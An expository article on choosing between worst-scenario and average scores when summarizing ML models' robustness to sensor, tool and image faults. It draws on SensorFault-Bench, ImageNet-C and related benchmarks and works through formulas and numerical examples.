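# Worst-Scenario and Average Scores for Robustness to Faults: Choosing the Headline Number in Model Evaluation

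## What goes into a single robustness number

A robustness test measures how much worse a machine-learning model performs when something goes wrong with its inputs or the tools it relies on. Ordinary evaluation doesn't measure this drop, which can be large, because it scores the model on clean test data with every sensor working and every tool responding on time. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) ran agents (programs in which a language model calls external tools to finish a task) with and without injected tool failures. The task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 with the failures. Sensor faults can also reduce performance. In an example from *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026), a constant offset on one of six wearable sensors made a model's heart-rate estimates inaccurate.

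A robustness test usually covers several faults and produces a result for each. Evaluators then reduce those results to one published figure, the headline number, which readers use to rank the models. This number is usually either the average result or the worst result, and the two can rank different models first on the same data.

### One fault, from sensor to score

Suppose a forecaster receives the past 96 hours of seven measurements from an electricity transformer and predicts the next 96 hours of all seven. One of the sensors jams, and from some hour onward it keeps sending the last value it measured. Nothing in the data flags the fault, and the stuck value is within the normal range. The transformer carries on as before, so the correct forecast is unchanged and only the input history is wrong.

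A fault scenario is one defined kind of disturbance applied to a model's inputs or tools, such as a stuck sensor, added noise, or a tool that times out. The scenario set is the fixed list of fault scenarios that the tester applies to every model.

Faults also vary in strength, so each scenario has a severity, usually a number from 0 (no disturbance) to 1 (the strongest the tester tries). The transformer task comes from *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026), which introduces SensorFault-Bench, a suite of eight sensor faults. For stuck sensors, severity controls both how many sensors stick and how long they stick. At severity 0.5, two of the seven sensors stick for 48 hours each. At severity 1, four of them stick for 95 of the 96 hours, so each gives a single real reading that is repeated to the end of the window.

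To score the forecaster, the tester first runs it on clean histories and compares its forecasts with what actually happened. The result is the clean error, here the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. The tester then runs the same forecaster on the same windows with the fault applied, which gives the fault-time error in the same units. Degradation is the ratio of the two:

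$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\text{fault-time error}}{\text{clean error}}$$

A degradation of 1 means the fault did no harm. Windmann and colleagues tested a neural forecaster called PatchTST on this task and measured a clean error of 0.431. With stuck sensors, averaged over all severities, its error rose to 0.566. Dividing gives a degradation of about 1.31, so stuck sensors raised the error by 31%. (Some benchmarks turn the ratio upside down or compare accuracies instead of errors, but the idea is the same.)

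### From thousands of errors to one figure

That 0.566 already summarizes many errors. Each forecast contains 672 predicted values (96 hours for each of seven measurements), and averaging their squared errors gives one error for the window. Windmann and colleagues sampled 10,000 test windows and ran each one clean and under all eight scenarios, which produces 90,000 window errors for one model on one dataset.

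*What are the best systems?* (2022), a paper on benchmarks for language systems, splits this kind of compression into two stages: combining scores over the individual items of a test, then combining the results over tasks. A robustness test has more to combine, and the chain typically has four links:

1. **Test items.** The errors on individual windows, questions or tasks become one error for a given fault at a given severity.
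2. **Severities.** The errors under mild and strong versions of a fault become one fault-time error for the scenario. Dividing by the clean error gives that scenario's degradation.
3. **Scenarios.** The degradations become one score for the model on that dataset. The formula used here is the aggregation rule, and most arguments about averages and worst cases concern this link.
4. **Datasets.** Often, though not always, the scores from several datasets become one overall score.

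Benchmarks handle the links differently. SensorFault-Bench draws a random severity for each window under each scenario, so a single average covers both items and severities. It reports its four datasets separately, so the chain stops at the third link.

Brandt and colleagues reduce each model's results to a single number. They apply ten types of fault to one sensor at a time, at 20 severities. On their heart-rate dataset, with six sensors and 12,940 test windows, this makes 1,200 fault conditions and about 15.5 million individual prediction errors per model. One of their summary measures averages the error over all 1,200 conditions and divides by the clean error. They then take the geometric mean over nine datasets (multiply the nine ratios and take the ninth root). For XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, the result is 1.281. That figure doesn't show how much the ratios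 vary between datasets, from 1.007 on a simulated chemical plant, where the faults hardly changed the error, to 2.159 on battery data, where they more than doubled it.

A score labeled "worst-case" usually takes the maximum at only one step in the calculation and averages at the others. The worst-scenario score in SensorFault-Bench, for example, is the largest of eight degradations, each averaged over windows and severities. PatchTST's score of 1.31 is therefore not an upper bound on the degradation of any particular forecast, or on the degradation from a stuck sensor at full severity.

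Other authors put the extreme elsewhere:

- Brandt and colleagues report the lowest severity at which any fault on any sensor makes the model no better than always guessing the training average. This is a minimum over fault type, sensor and severity together, which is stricter than most. The error at each of those points is still an average over test windows.
- *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a study of models that take in text, video and sound, defines a "worst-variant accuracy". It averages over test samples first and then takes the lowest accuracy among several random variants of the same corruption. A low value may reflect one unlucky draw of the corruption rather than an especially harmful kind of fault.
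- *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) works with multiple-choice questions and applies the worst case to each question separately. A question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every permutation tested, and the average over questions comes afterwards.

All of these are reasonable things to measure, but they differ, so readers can't sensibly compare "worst-case" figures from two benchmarks until they have checked at which step each benchmark takes the maximum or minimum.

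### The two scores as formulas

Write $E_0(f)$ for the clean error of model $f$ and $E_p(f)$ for its fault-time error under scenario $p$, with items and severities already averaged. The degradation under that scenario is $D_p(f) = E_p(f)/E_0(f)$. If $P$ is the scenario set and $|P|$ the number of scenarios in it, then

$$\text{worst-scenario score:}\quad D_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{p \in P} D_p(f)$$

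$$\text{mean-scenario score:}\quad D_{\text{mean}}(f) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} D_p(f)$$

Lower is better for both the worst-scenario score and the mean-scenario score. The clean error $E_0(f)$ is the same in every scenario, so the tester can divide by it before or after combining the scenarios and get the same result. For the same reason, the scenario with the largest degradation for a given model is also the one with the largest fault-time error. The worst-scenario score is never lower than the mean-scenario score, and the two are equal only when every scenario degrades the model equally.

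Worst-scenario and average scores can differ widely, as a made-up example shows. Models A and B have the same clean error, and a tester runs both on the same eight fault scenarios. Model A's error barely changes in seven of them but triples when a sensor sticks. Model B's error rises moderately in all eight.

| | Seven other scenarios | Stuck sensor | Mean-scenario score | Worst-scenario score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
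| Model A | 1.05 each | 3.00 | 1.294 | 3.00 |
| Model B | 1.30 each | 1.30 | 1.300 | 1.30 |

Model A's mean is (7 × 1.05 + 3.00) / 8, or 1.294, slightly better than B's 1.300. On the worst scenario B is much better, at 1.30 against A's 3.00. Both calculations are correct, and more data wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it comes entirely from the aggregation rule.

The numbers are invented, but real faults also differ a lot in how much damage they do. Brandt and colleagues broke their results down by fault type and found that the typical degradation across models ranged from 1.073, for soft clipping of extreme readings, to 1.922, for sensors stuck at a constant value.

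### Why people want one number

People mostly want a single robustness number because they have something to decide. A leaderboard has to rank models, an engineer with one slot to fill has to pick one, and a buyer or regulator may need a pass mark. If the rule is that no fault may more than double the error, model B passes and model A fails. If the average degradation must stay below 1.5 instead, both pass.

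We need a formula to choose between two models only when each does better than the other under some faults, as A and B do. Ranking countries raises the same problem. Charles et al. (2022), in *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy*, quote Munda and Nardo's 2003 explanation that composite indicators come from the need to rank countries when none of them performs strictly better than another.

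Benchmarks can also be too large for most readers to work through in full. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) studied one with 27 models and 51 datasets. They accept that an aggregate is useful for finding a dependable default model, but they show that an imaginary model placed sixth on every dataset can come first overall by average rank, even though it isn't the best choice for any of them.

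### What one number loses

A single score leaves out much of the information in eight degradations. Suppose a reader knows only that a model's mean-scenario score over eight scenarios is 1.294 and that no fault improved its results. The eight degradations then add up to 10.35, and each is at least 1. The largest could be anywhere from 1.294, if all eight are equal, to 3.35, if the other seven are 1. Similarly, a worst-scenario score of 3.00 fits any mean from 1.25, if the other seven faults have no effect, to 3.00, if all eight are equally bad. Neither score shows which fault did the damage, and that may be all that matters to someone whose sensors never stick. Because both scores are ratios, they also leave out the level of the clean error. The example avoids this problem by giving models A and B equal clean errors.

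In *Quantifying Robustness*, an earlier paper from some of the SensorFault-Bench group, Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025) argue that an average may dilute a complete failure in one scenario, while a score based only on the worst scenario may ignore gradual harm in the others. They instead multiplied the per-scenario scores, which is one of several rules that fall between the mean and the maximum.

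Another option is to leave some results out of the average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) averages its measures of consistency, predictability and robustness (including robustness to tool timeouts and error responses) into one score for comparing agents. It leaves safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look fine on average. Instead, it treats any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

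The same loss happens when the groups are kinds of data rather than kinds of fault. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) compared forecasting methods on data from an online marketplace, split into four classes of demand. Three different methods led the four classes, and the overall winner led only two. The choice of unit to average over affected the result more than any difference between the methods.

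Some leaderboard users would rather see the component scores. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), based on interviews with eight computer science researchers, recommends detailed breakdowns by domain over a single composite ranking. That seems right for a researcher with time to read them, but breakdowns don't help much with setting a pass mark or ranking models, so the single figure is likely to stay. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores go out of date, makes a complaint that is probably more useful, which is that leaderboards don't state how they combine scores. Choosing between an average and a rule that penalizes weak spots means choosing how pessimistic to be, and when the rule isn't stated, readers adopt that choice without knowing it.

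### The order of the decisions

Anyone who publishes a headline number has to make several choices, and the early ones limit what the later ones can fix.

1. **Which faults, and how strong?** Remove one of the seven mild scenarios from the example and model A's mean rises to 1.329. B then wins on both scores, though neither model has changed.
2. **How to express the harm within one scenario.** Degradation is a ratio to the model's own clean error, and other measures can order the same models differently.
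3. **Which aggregation rule to use over the scenarios:** the mean, the maximum or something between them.
4. **Where the worst case applies.** The tester can look for the one scenario that does most harm overall, or for the scenario that does most harm to each test item.
5. **How much of the result is noise.** The largest of eight noisy estimates tends to come out too high, a problem the mean doesn't share.

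It makes sense only then to rank models by the number or use it to judge whether a training method has made a model more robust.

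## Fixing the fault scenarios and their severity first

Testers have to fix the scenario set before choosing the aggregation rule because the mean and the maximum both depend on the set and respond differently when it changes. A tester who leaves the set open until the results are in can also end up, deliberately or not, with a set that suits a favored model. The example of models A and B above shows that a small change to the set is enough.

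### Adding a scenario

An extra scenario can raise a maximum or leave it where it was, but it can't lower it. If set $Q$ contains every scenario in $P$ and some more, then for any model $f$

$$\max_{p \in P} D_p(f) \le \max_{p \in Q} D_p(f)$$

Adding a scenario can raise or lower the mean degradation. If the mean over $n$ scenarios is $D_{\text{mean}}$ and the new scenario has degradation $x$, the new mean is $D_{\text{mean}} + (x - D_{\text{mean}})/(n+1)$.

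Suppose one team tests model A on only the seven mild scenarios and reports a worst-scenario score of 1.05, while another tests model B on all eight and reports 1.30. Model A's score is lower, but it would have been 3.00 if the first team had included the eighth scenario. Worst-scenario scores from different sets are therefore not generally comparable. If one set contains the other, however, a model's score on the larger set is an upper limit on its score on the smaller, so model B would score at most 1.30 on any seven of the eight scenarios. The same problem arises when a new release of a benchmark adds a fault. Every older worst-scenario score may then be too low, and the older models need a rerun.

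### Near-duplicate scenarios

Copying a scenario has the same effect on a mean as doubling its weight. Suppose the tester adds a second stuck-sensor fault, in which the sensor repeats its average reading instead of its last one, and both models respond exactly as they did to the first. Model A's mean rises from 1.294 to 1.483 while B's stays at 1.300, turning a near tie into a clear win for B. If the tester instead adds three more variants of a mild fault, A's mean falls to 1.227 and A wins. In both cases, the worst-scenario scores stay at 3.00 for A and 1.30 for B. Real variants are rarely exact copies, so a maximum might rise from 3.00 to 3.05.

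This matters for ImageNet-C, a widely used robustness benchmark for image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to a standard set of photographs:

- **Noise (3):** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- **Blur (4):** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur.
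- **Weather (4):** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital (4):** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The headline number is an equally weighted average over the 15 fault types, after scaling for difficulty. Noise makes up 20% of the score and blur 27% only because the benchmark has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, tested whether these corruptions are separate. For each pair, they compared three versions of the same network, one trained partly on images with the first corruption, one partly on images with the second, and one on clean images only. Two corruptions overlap if training on either one protects the network against the other. The noises overlapped heavily with each other, and corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation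 and JPEG) overlapped as a group.

They then split the benchmark into the eight corruptions that overlap most (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They scored a standard network and four that other researchers had trained for robustness, and all four improved more on the overlapping eight. The table below shows the standard network and two of the four: AugMix, which trains on mixtures of image distortions, and ANT, which trains on noise. Lower scores are better, and the last two columns are calculated from the group averages.

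| | Eight overlapping corruptions | Seven others | Average of all 15 | Average with the eight counted as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 81 | 73 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 65.5 | 65.1 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 63.7 | 67.0 |

ANT beats AugMix on the benchmark as it stands but loses if the eight corruptions are counted as one. Counting them as one goes too far, since blur and noise are different faults, but AugMix comes out ahead whenever the eight carry less than a third of the total weight. In ImageNet-C they carry 53%. Laugros and colleagues attribute the lopsided gains to this imbalance, because three of the four methods had used ImageNet-C as their benchmark. Noise and blur may also be easier to train against, and the table isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

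They suggest admitting a new corruption only if it overlaps with none already in the benchmark. There is some evidence that variety helps. In a follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six groups. Across 21 models, robustness to two corruptions from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, against 0.10 for corruptions from different groups. They then drew thousands of small benchmarks at random and checked how well each one predicted robustness to natural changes, such as objects photographed at odd angles. For the odd-angle photographs, the average correlation was 0.695 with six corruptions from only two groups and 0.757 with one corruption from each of the six groups. The improvement is modest, but it appeared on all five natural datasets they tried.

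Weighting by group instead of by corruption would also deal with duplicates, provided people agree on the groups. They don't always agree, even for ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich put brightness under weather, while *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists it under digital changes.

Ordinary leaderboards have the same weakness. *BenchScope* (2026) analyzed a composite of six language-model tests, two of which, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically (correlation 0.96). Dropping MMLU-Pro barely changed the overall order, but the leader fell to fourth. The choice of tests affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did.

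### SensorFault-Bench as a model protocol

SensorFault-Bench, the source of the stuck-sensor example, is a good protocol to copy because Windmann and colleagues wrote down each of these choices and then tested several of them. It has four datasets of hourly readings, and every model receives the past 96 hours from all the sensors.

| Dataset | Input | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air Tiantan | 12 pollution and weather channels | Fine-particle pollution for 6 hours |
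| Penmanshiel WT08 | 65 channels from one wind turbine | Power output for 6 hours |
| ETTh1 | 7 channels from a transformer | All 7 channels for 96 hours |
| Traffic | 862 road-occupancy sensors | All 862 channels for 96 hours |

All four use the same eight fault scenarios, which fall into three classes according to whether they change the recorded values, the timing of the readings or their availability. "SD" below is the sensor's standard deviation in the training data, which puts sensors with different units on one scale.

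| Class | Scenario | Effect at severity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Drift | Adds 0.75 SD to every reading |
| Value | Attenuation | Shrinks each reading's distance from the sensor's average to a quarter |
| Value | Noise | Adds random noise of 1 SD |
| Value | Spike | Adds 7.5 SD to a single reading |
| Timing | TimeStretch | Slows half the history down fivefold |
| Timing | TimeCompress | Speeds half the history up tenfold, repeating the last value if the data runs out |
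| Availability | StuckSensor | Repeats one reading to the end of the history |
| Availability | MissingData | Blanks all sensors together for about half the history and fills the gap with the last value |

MissingData always hits every sensor. The other seven faults hit a random selection, which grows with severity from one sensor to half of them. (In the Beijing data they leave out wind direction, which is a category and not a measurement.)

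The benchmark's random severities are uniform between 0 and 1. If $E_{p,s}(f)$ is the error of model $f$ under scenario $p$ at severity $s$, the worst-scenario score, which averages over severity before taking the maximum, therefore estimates

$$D_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{p \in P} \; \frac{1}{E_0(f)} \int_0^1 E_{p,s}(f)\, ds$$

Windmann and colleagues decided against testing only at full severity, although it would be simpler. Two models can have the same error at full severity even if one started to deteriorate much earlier, and the score would depend too heavily on where the designer set the top of the scale. Two more invented models illustrate both problems. Model C is unaffected, with a degradation of 1.0, up to severity 0.8, and then its degradation climbs steadily to 3.0 at severity 1. Model D's climbs steadily from 1.0 at severity 0 to 3.0 at severity 1. They tie at full severity,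 but their averages are 1.2 and 2.0. If the designer lowers the top of the scale by a fifth, Model C's full-severity score drops from 3.0 to 1.0, while its average drops only from 1.2 to 1.0.

C's average score of 1.2 doesn't show that its error triples at full strength. An engineer who mainly fears the most severe faults also needs the results by severity.

A mild scenario can change the mean without affecting the worst-scenario score. TimeCompress was never any model's worst fault in 84 results for forecasting models or in 168 comparisons involving robustness methods, so dropping it would leave all of those worst-scenario scores unchanged, but it counts for an eighth of a mean over the eight scenarios. StuckSensor and MissingData partly duplicate each other because both give the model flat stretches of data, so a mean counts that weakness twice.

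### How much the severity settings matter

A uniform draw makes severe faults as common as mild ones, which is rarely true of real equipment. As a check, Windmann and colleagues re-scored the same seven forecasting models with severities drawn more often from the mild end, which cut the average severity from 1/2 to 1/3. The scores fell a lot. On Traffic, for example, the worst-scenario degradation of Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecaster used without further training, fell from 1.911 to 1.382. But on each of the four datasets, the same model as before had the lowest worst-scenario degradation.

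Absolute error was less stable. The leader in worst-scenario fault-time error changed on two of the four datasets. On the wind turbine the new leader won by only about 0.001, which is close to a tie. On Traffic the margin was 0.042, and the reason is easy to see:

| Traffic dataset | Clean error | Worst-scenario error, uniform severity | Worst-scenario error, mostly mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.728 | 0.666 |
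| PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.759 | 0.624 |

PatchTST is more accurate on clean data but suffers more from faults. The milder the faults, the more its head start counts.

Under the standard rule, a mild fault is both weak and confined to a few sensors, so severity combines a fault's strength with the number of sensors it affects. To separate the two, Windmann and colleagues also ran tests that fixed the share of affected sensors, first at a quarter and then at half, while strength still varied. Average worst-scenario degradation fell on every dataset, by between 0.04 and 0.10, when a quarter of the sensors were affected, and rose on every dataset, by between 0.07 and 0.15, when half were. The order of the models hardly changed. Its rank correlation with the order under the standard protocol (1 means an identical order) was at least 0.964 in seven of the eight cases and 0.857 in the other, Traffic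 with half the sensors affected. In that case the worst scenario also changed for five of the seven models, but only from one of the two availability faults to the other.

So the rankings by degradation are fairly stable under these changes, even though the scores themselves are not. However, none of the checks changed the top of the severity scale. A maximum is especially sensitive to that setting, because making a single fault stronger can change which model ranks first.

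Even an identical scenario set doesn't make scores comparable across tasks. When Windmann and colleagues had PatchTST forecast only the transformer's oil temperature, 6 hours ahead, its worst-scenario degradation was 6.22 instead of 1.31, and the worst fault was attenuation instead of a stuck sensor. The input sensors and fault settings were the same. Much of the increase comes from the lower clean error on the easier task (0.018 against 0.431), which makes any added error larger in relative terms.

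### Which faults to admit

A single scenario can determine the worst-scenario score, so a scenario should be included only if it can occur in the intended use, leaves the task solvable, and is roughly as severe as the others.

SensorFault-Bench includes a type of fault only if domain experts or studies of sensor data have described it and it recurs in working systems, but it doesn't require an estimate of how often the fault occurs. This rule excludes adversarial attacks, which are input changes computed to fool a particular model, because sensors don't fail that way.

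Solvability is easier to overlook. Suppose the tester gives models A and B a ninth scenario, in which all seven sensors read zero for the entire 96 hours. Neither model has any useful input, and each model's error rises sixfold.

| | Worst of 8 | Worst of 9 | Mean of 8 | Mean of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.294 | 1.817 |
| Model B | 1.30 | 6.00 | 1.300 | 1.822 |

The large gap between the models' worst-scenario scores has disappeared. If they had scored 5.9 and 6.1 instead, A would rank first because it guesses slightly better with no information. The models' means also rise, but the gap between them barely changes.

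A terrible result doesn't prove that a scenario is impossible, though. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. One fault removes the readings of the arm's position. At the strongest setting, where every reading is zero, three models fell to 7% or less of their normal success rate, while the other four did about as well as at the mildest setting. The task can evidently be solved from the camera images, so the fault is fair and the three failures are informative.

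Another fault in LIBERO-MOR is more doubtful. It deletes descriptive words from the instruction, with 92% probability at the strongest setting, but success still means completing the original task. One of the tasks is to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow and white mug on the right plate. Without the colors and sides, a person couldn't know which mug goes where. Two sensible checks for any fault are to have a person try the task under it and to test a model trained on it.

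Comparable strength is the hardest condition to meet, because faults have no common unit. Suppose the tester makes one of the seven mild scenarios, say noise, seven times as strong, and the harm grows in proportion. Model B's degradation under noise rises from 1.30 to 3.10, and model A's from 1.05 to 1.35. Model A now has the better worst-scenario score, 3.00 against 3.10, only because the tester changed the severity of one scenario.

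Windmann and colleagues set the severity limits partly by judgment. A stuck sensor can stay stuck for the whole history, but a blackout of all sensors lasts at most half of it, because a blackout removes more information per hour. Published measurements guided some of the limits. For example, aerospace studies report faults that scale readings by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7, and the benchmark goes down to 0.25. Windmann and colleagues describe the limits as stress settings rather than estimates of what happens in the field, and they let users recalibrate them to the recorded faults of a particular system.

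### What equal weights mean

Some designers would say that a scenario set doesn't need to resemble real use so closely. LIBERO-MOR gives equal weight to 22 faults. Ten affect vision and two affect the robot's surroundings, so vision makes up 45% of the overall score and surroundings 9%. Chen and colleagues weighted the faults equally because this is transparent and easy to reproduce. In their view, the overall score describes a specified mixture of tests, not any particular deployment, and readers with other conditions should look at the separate results.

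The mix of faults affects the average. Under faults, the seven models kept on average 57.8% of their normal success rate. Weighting the five areas equally (vision, language, the arm's own sensors, its actions and its surroundings) would raise this to 60.1%, because the models did best under changes to the surroundings, the area with the fewest faults. Someone running robots over a slow network would care more about delayed commands, under which the models kept only 47.7%.

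This is a sound defense of a mean, as long as the list of faults appears next to the score. It is a weaker defense of a maximum, which has no weights to declare and depends only on which scenarios are included. One impossible fault among 22 has less than 5% of the weight in a mean, but it can determine the maximum for every model. A benchmark that reports a worst-scenario score therefore needs stricter rules for including scenarios than one that reports an average. It should also publish the degradation under each scenario, so that a reader who rejects one of the faults can remove it and recalculate the maximum.

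## Measuring degradation within each scenario

Once the tester has fixed the scenario set, each model has one clean error and a fault-time error for every scenario. The tester then decides how to express the harm, and this choice can change which scenario counts as a model's worst.

Besides degradation, two other measures are common. If $r$ is a reference model that the tester picks once and compares every other model with, the three are

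$$\text{absolute increase: } E_p(f) - E_0(f) \qquad \text{degradation: } \frac{E_p(f)}{E_0(f)} \qquad \text{reference ratio: } \frac{E_p(f)}{E_p(r)}$$

Suppose an image classifier's error is 0.10 on clean images, 0.30 under noise and 0.25 under blur. The reference model's error is 0.60 under noise and 0.40 under blur.

| | Noise | Blur | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute increase | 0.20 | 0.15 | Noise |
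| Degradation | 3.0 | 2.5 | Noise |
| Reference ratio | 0.50 | 0.625 | Blur |

The absolute increase always picks the same worst scenario as degradation, since both use the model's one clean error. The reference ratio can pick a different one because it divides by the reference model's error, which varies by scenario. Here the reference model's error under noise is so high that an error of 0.30 gives a low ratio.

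This classifier compares worst with the other model under blur, but noise harms it most. An engineer deciding which fault to guard against needs to know about the noise.

### Corruption error in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C made the reference ratio popular. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the reference and defined the corruption error of a network $f$ on corruption $c$ as

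$$\text{CE}_c(f) = \frac{E_c(f)}{E_c(\text{AlexNet})}$$

where $E_c$ is the error rate under that corruption, averaged over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, usually as a percentage, so AlexNet itself scores 100%. They divided by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

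Any baseline gives a usable score, even one that gets every image wrong, but the choice determines how much each type of corruption counts in the average. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error rates, which run from 56% under brightness changes to 92% under impulse noise. With AlexNet as the baseline, an extra percentage point of error under brightness changes therefore adds 1.6 times as much to the mCE as an extra point under impulse noise. The two would count equally if the baseline were always wrong.

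Hendrycks and Dietterich also wanted to measure how far a network declines from its own clean performance, so they defined a relative corruption error:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f) = \frac{E_c(f) - E_0(f)}{E_c(\text{AlexNet}) - E_0(\text{AlexNet})}$$

This version follows Wang and colleagues, who state explicitly that they subtract the clean error at every severity. The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions.

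These measures give conflicting results on real data. ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, has a clean error of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. For each corruption, multiplying ResNet-50's published corruption error by AlexNet's error rate gives ResNet-50's own error rate, from which the other measures can be calculated.

| ResNet-50 | Impulse noise | Frosted-glass blur | Elastic distortion |
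|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 76.6% | 73.5% | 54.9% |
| Degradation | 3.20 | 3.08 | 2.30 |
| Corruption error | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Relative corruption error | 1.08 | 1.27 | 1.47 |

The worst of the 15 corruptions is impulse noise by degradation, frosted-glass blur by corruption error, and elastic distortion by relative corruption error. Elastic distortion is one of the milder corruptions for ResNet-50, whose average error over all 15 is about 61%, but it ranks worst by relative corruption error because it raises AlexNet's error so little.

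The choice of measure also affects how much progress there appears to be. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, which looks like a large gain in robustness, but the relative mCE rose slightly, to about 105% on the same figures. In an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement and that robustness itself had barely changed.

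Windmann and colleagues tried the reference ratio on the forecasters in SensorFault-Bench. Their reference was the seasonal naive forecaster, which repeats the most recent hour or day of readings. In most cases, the worst scenario by reference ratio was different from the one with the largest degradation, so they don't use the ratio to decide which scenario is worst.

They do credit the reference ratio with one advantage. If an update doubles both a model's clean error and its fault-time errors, the reference ratio doubles, whereas degradation stays the same even though the model has become much worse.

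### Ratios of error and ratios of accuracy

Many benchmarks measure accuracy instead of error, and the two kinds of ratio can put models in opposite orders.

| Accuracy, clean to faulty | Points lost | Ratio of errors | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 98% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.990 |
| 80% to 70% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.875 |

The classifier that starts at 99% looks more fragile by the ratio of errors but much more robust by the other two measures. If staff have to correct every mistake, the fault doubles their work with that classifier and increases it by half with the other. But the fault causes ten extra mistakes per hundred cases with the other classifier, compared with one for the classifier that starts at 99%.

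The maximum ratio of errors also depends on the clean error. A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time could in principle reach a degradation of 100, while one that is wrong half the time can't go above 2. The second classifier would therefore always pass a rule that allows faults to double the error but no more.

Forecasting errors have no such ceiling, but the degradation score still depends on the error measure. When the mean squared error doubles, its square root, which is in the same units as the forecast, rises by only 41%. PatchTST's degradation of 1.31 with stuck sensors would be about 1.14 on that scale. Taking the root doesn't change which scenario is worst, but a pass mark of 2 would then allow the mean squared error to quadruple.

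Object detection has an accuracy-style score called average precision, where higher is better. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to detection datasets and defined two summaries. If $P_c$ is a detector's score under corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities, and $P_0$ is its clean score, the mean performance under corruption (mPC) and the relative performance under corruption (rPC) are

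$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} P_c \qquad\qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_0}$$

Four of their detectors on the COCO dataset show how the measures differ. A backbone is the part of a detector that turns the image into features.

| Detector | Clean score | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, larger backbone | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
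| Cascade R-CNN | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| RetinaNet | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |

The larger backbone leaves the loss in points almost unchanged but raises the rPC by more than six percentage points. Whether it made the detector more robust therefore depends on whether corruption should lower the score by a fixed number of points or by a fixed share, and the data don't show which. RetinaNet has a slightly higher rPC than Cascade R-CNN, but Cascade R-CNN is more accurate on corrupted images. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC and also require every submission to include the clean score and the rPC.

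A score divided by clean accuracy can still be related to accuracy. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors under noise, describes the ratio of noisy to clean accuracy as independent of absolute performance, but also reports a linear relationship between that ratio and accuracy across models. More accurate detectors may really be more robust. Part of the relationship could also come from the arithmetic, since the same ten-point loss leaves 89% of an accuracy of 90% but only 83% of one of 60%.

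For AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues use the ratio of accuracies but cap it at 1:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

Rabanser and colleagues use the same formula for changes to the agent's environment and for reworded instructions, then average the three ratios. Capping each ratio at 1 stops a gain under one disturbance from canceling a loss under another. Uncapped ratios of 1.10 and 0.90 average 1.00, while the capped ones average 0.95. The cap also biases the average downward when there are few tasks, as in their customer-service benchmark, which has 26. If a fault has no real effect on an agent, chance will push the ratio above 1 about as often as below it. The cap lowers only the ratios above 1, so the average comes out a little under 1. Rabanser and colleagues describe their approach to normalization as a subjective design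 choice.

All these measures start from total accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a model identifies 60 of 100 images correctly, and at lower resolution it gets ten of those wrong but ten others right. Its accuracy is still 60%, so every ratio above equals 1. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) found that this matters when comparing vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The small Qwen2-VL-2B was more robust than Qwen3-VL-8B on a measure of how much accuracy changes between resolutions (0.078 against 0.109, lower being better), but less robust on a measure of how many initially correct answers stay correct (0.793 against 0.816, higher being better).

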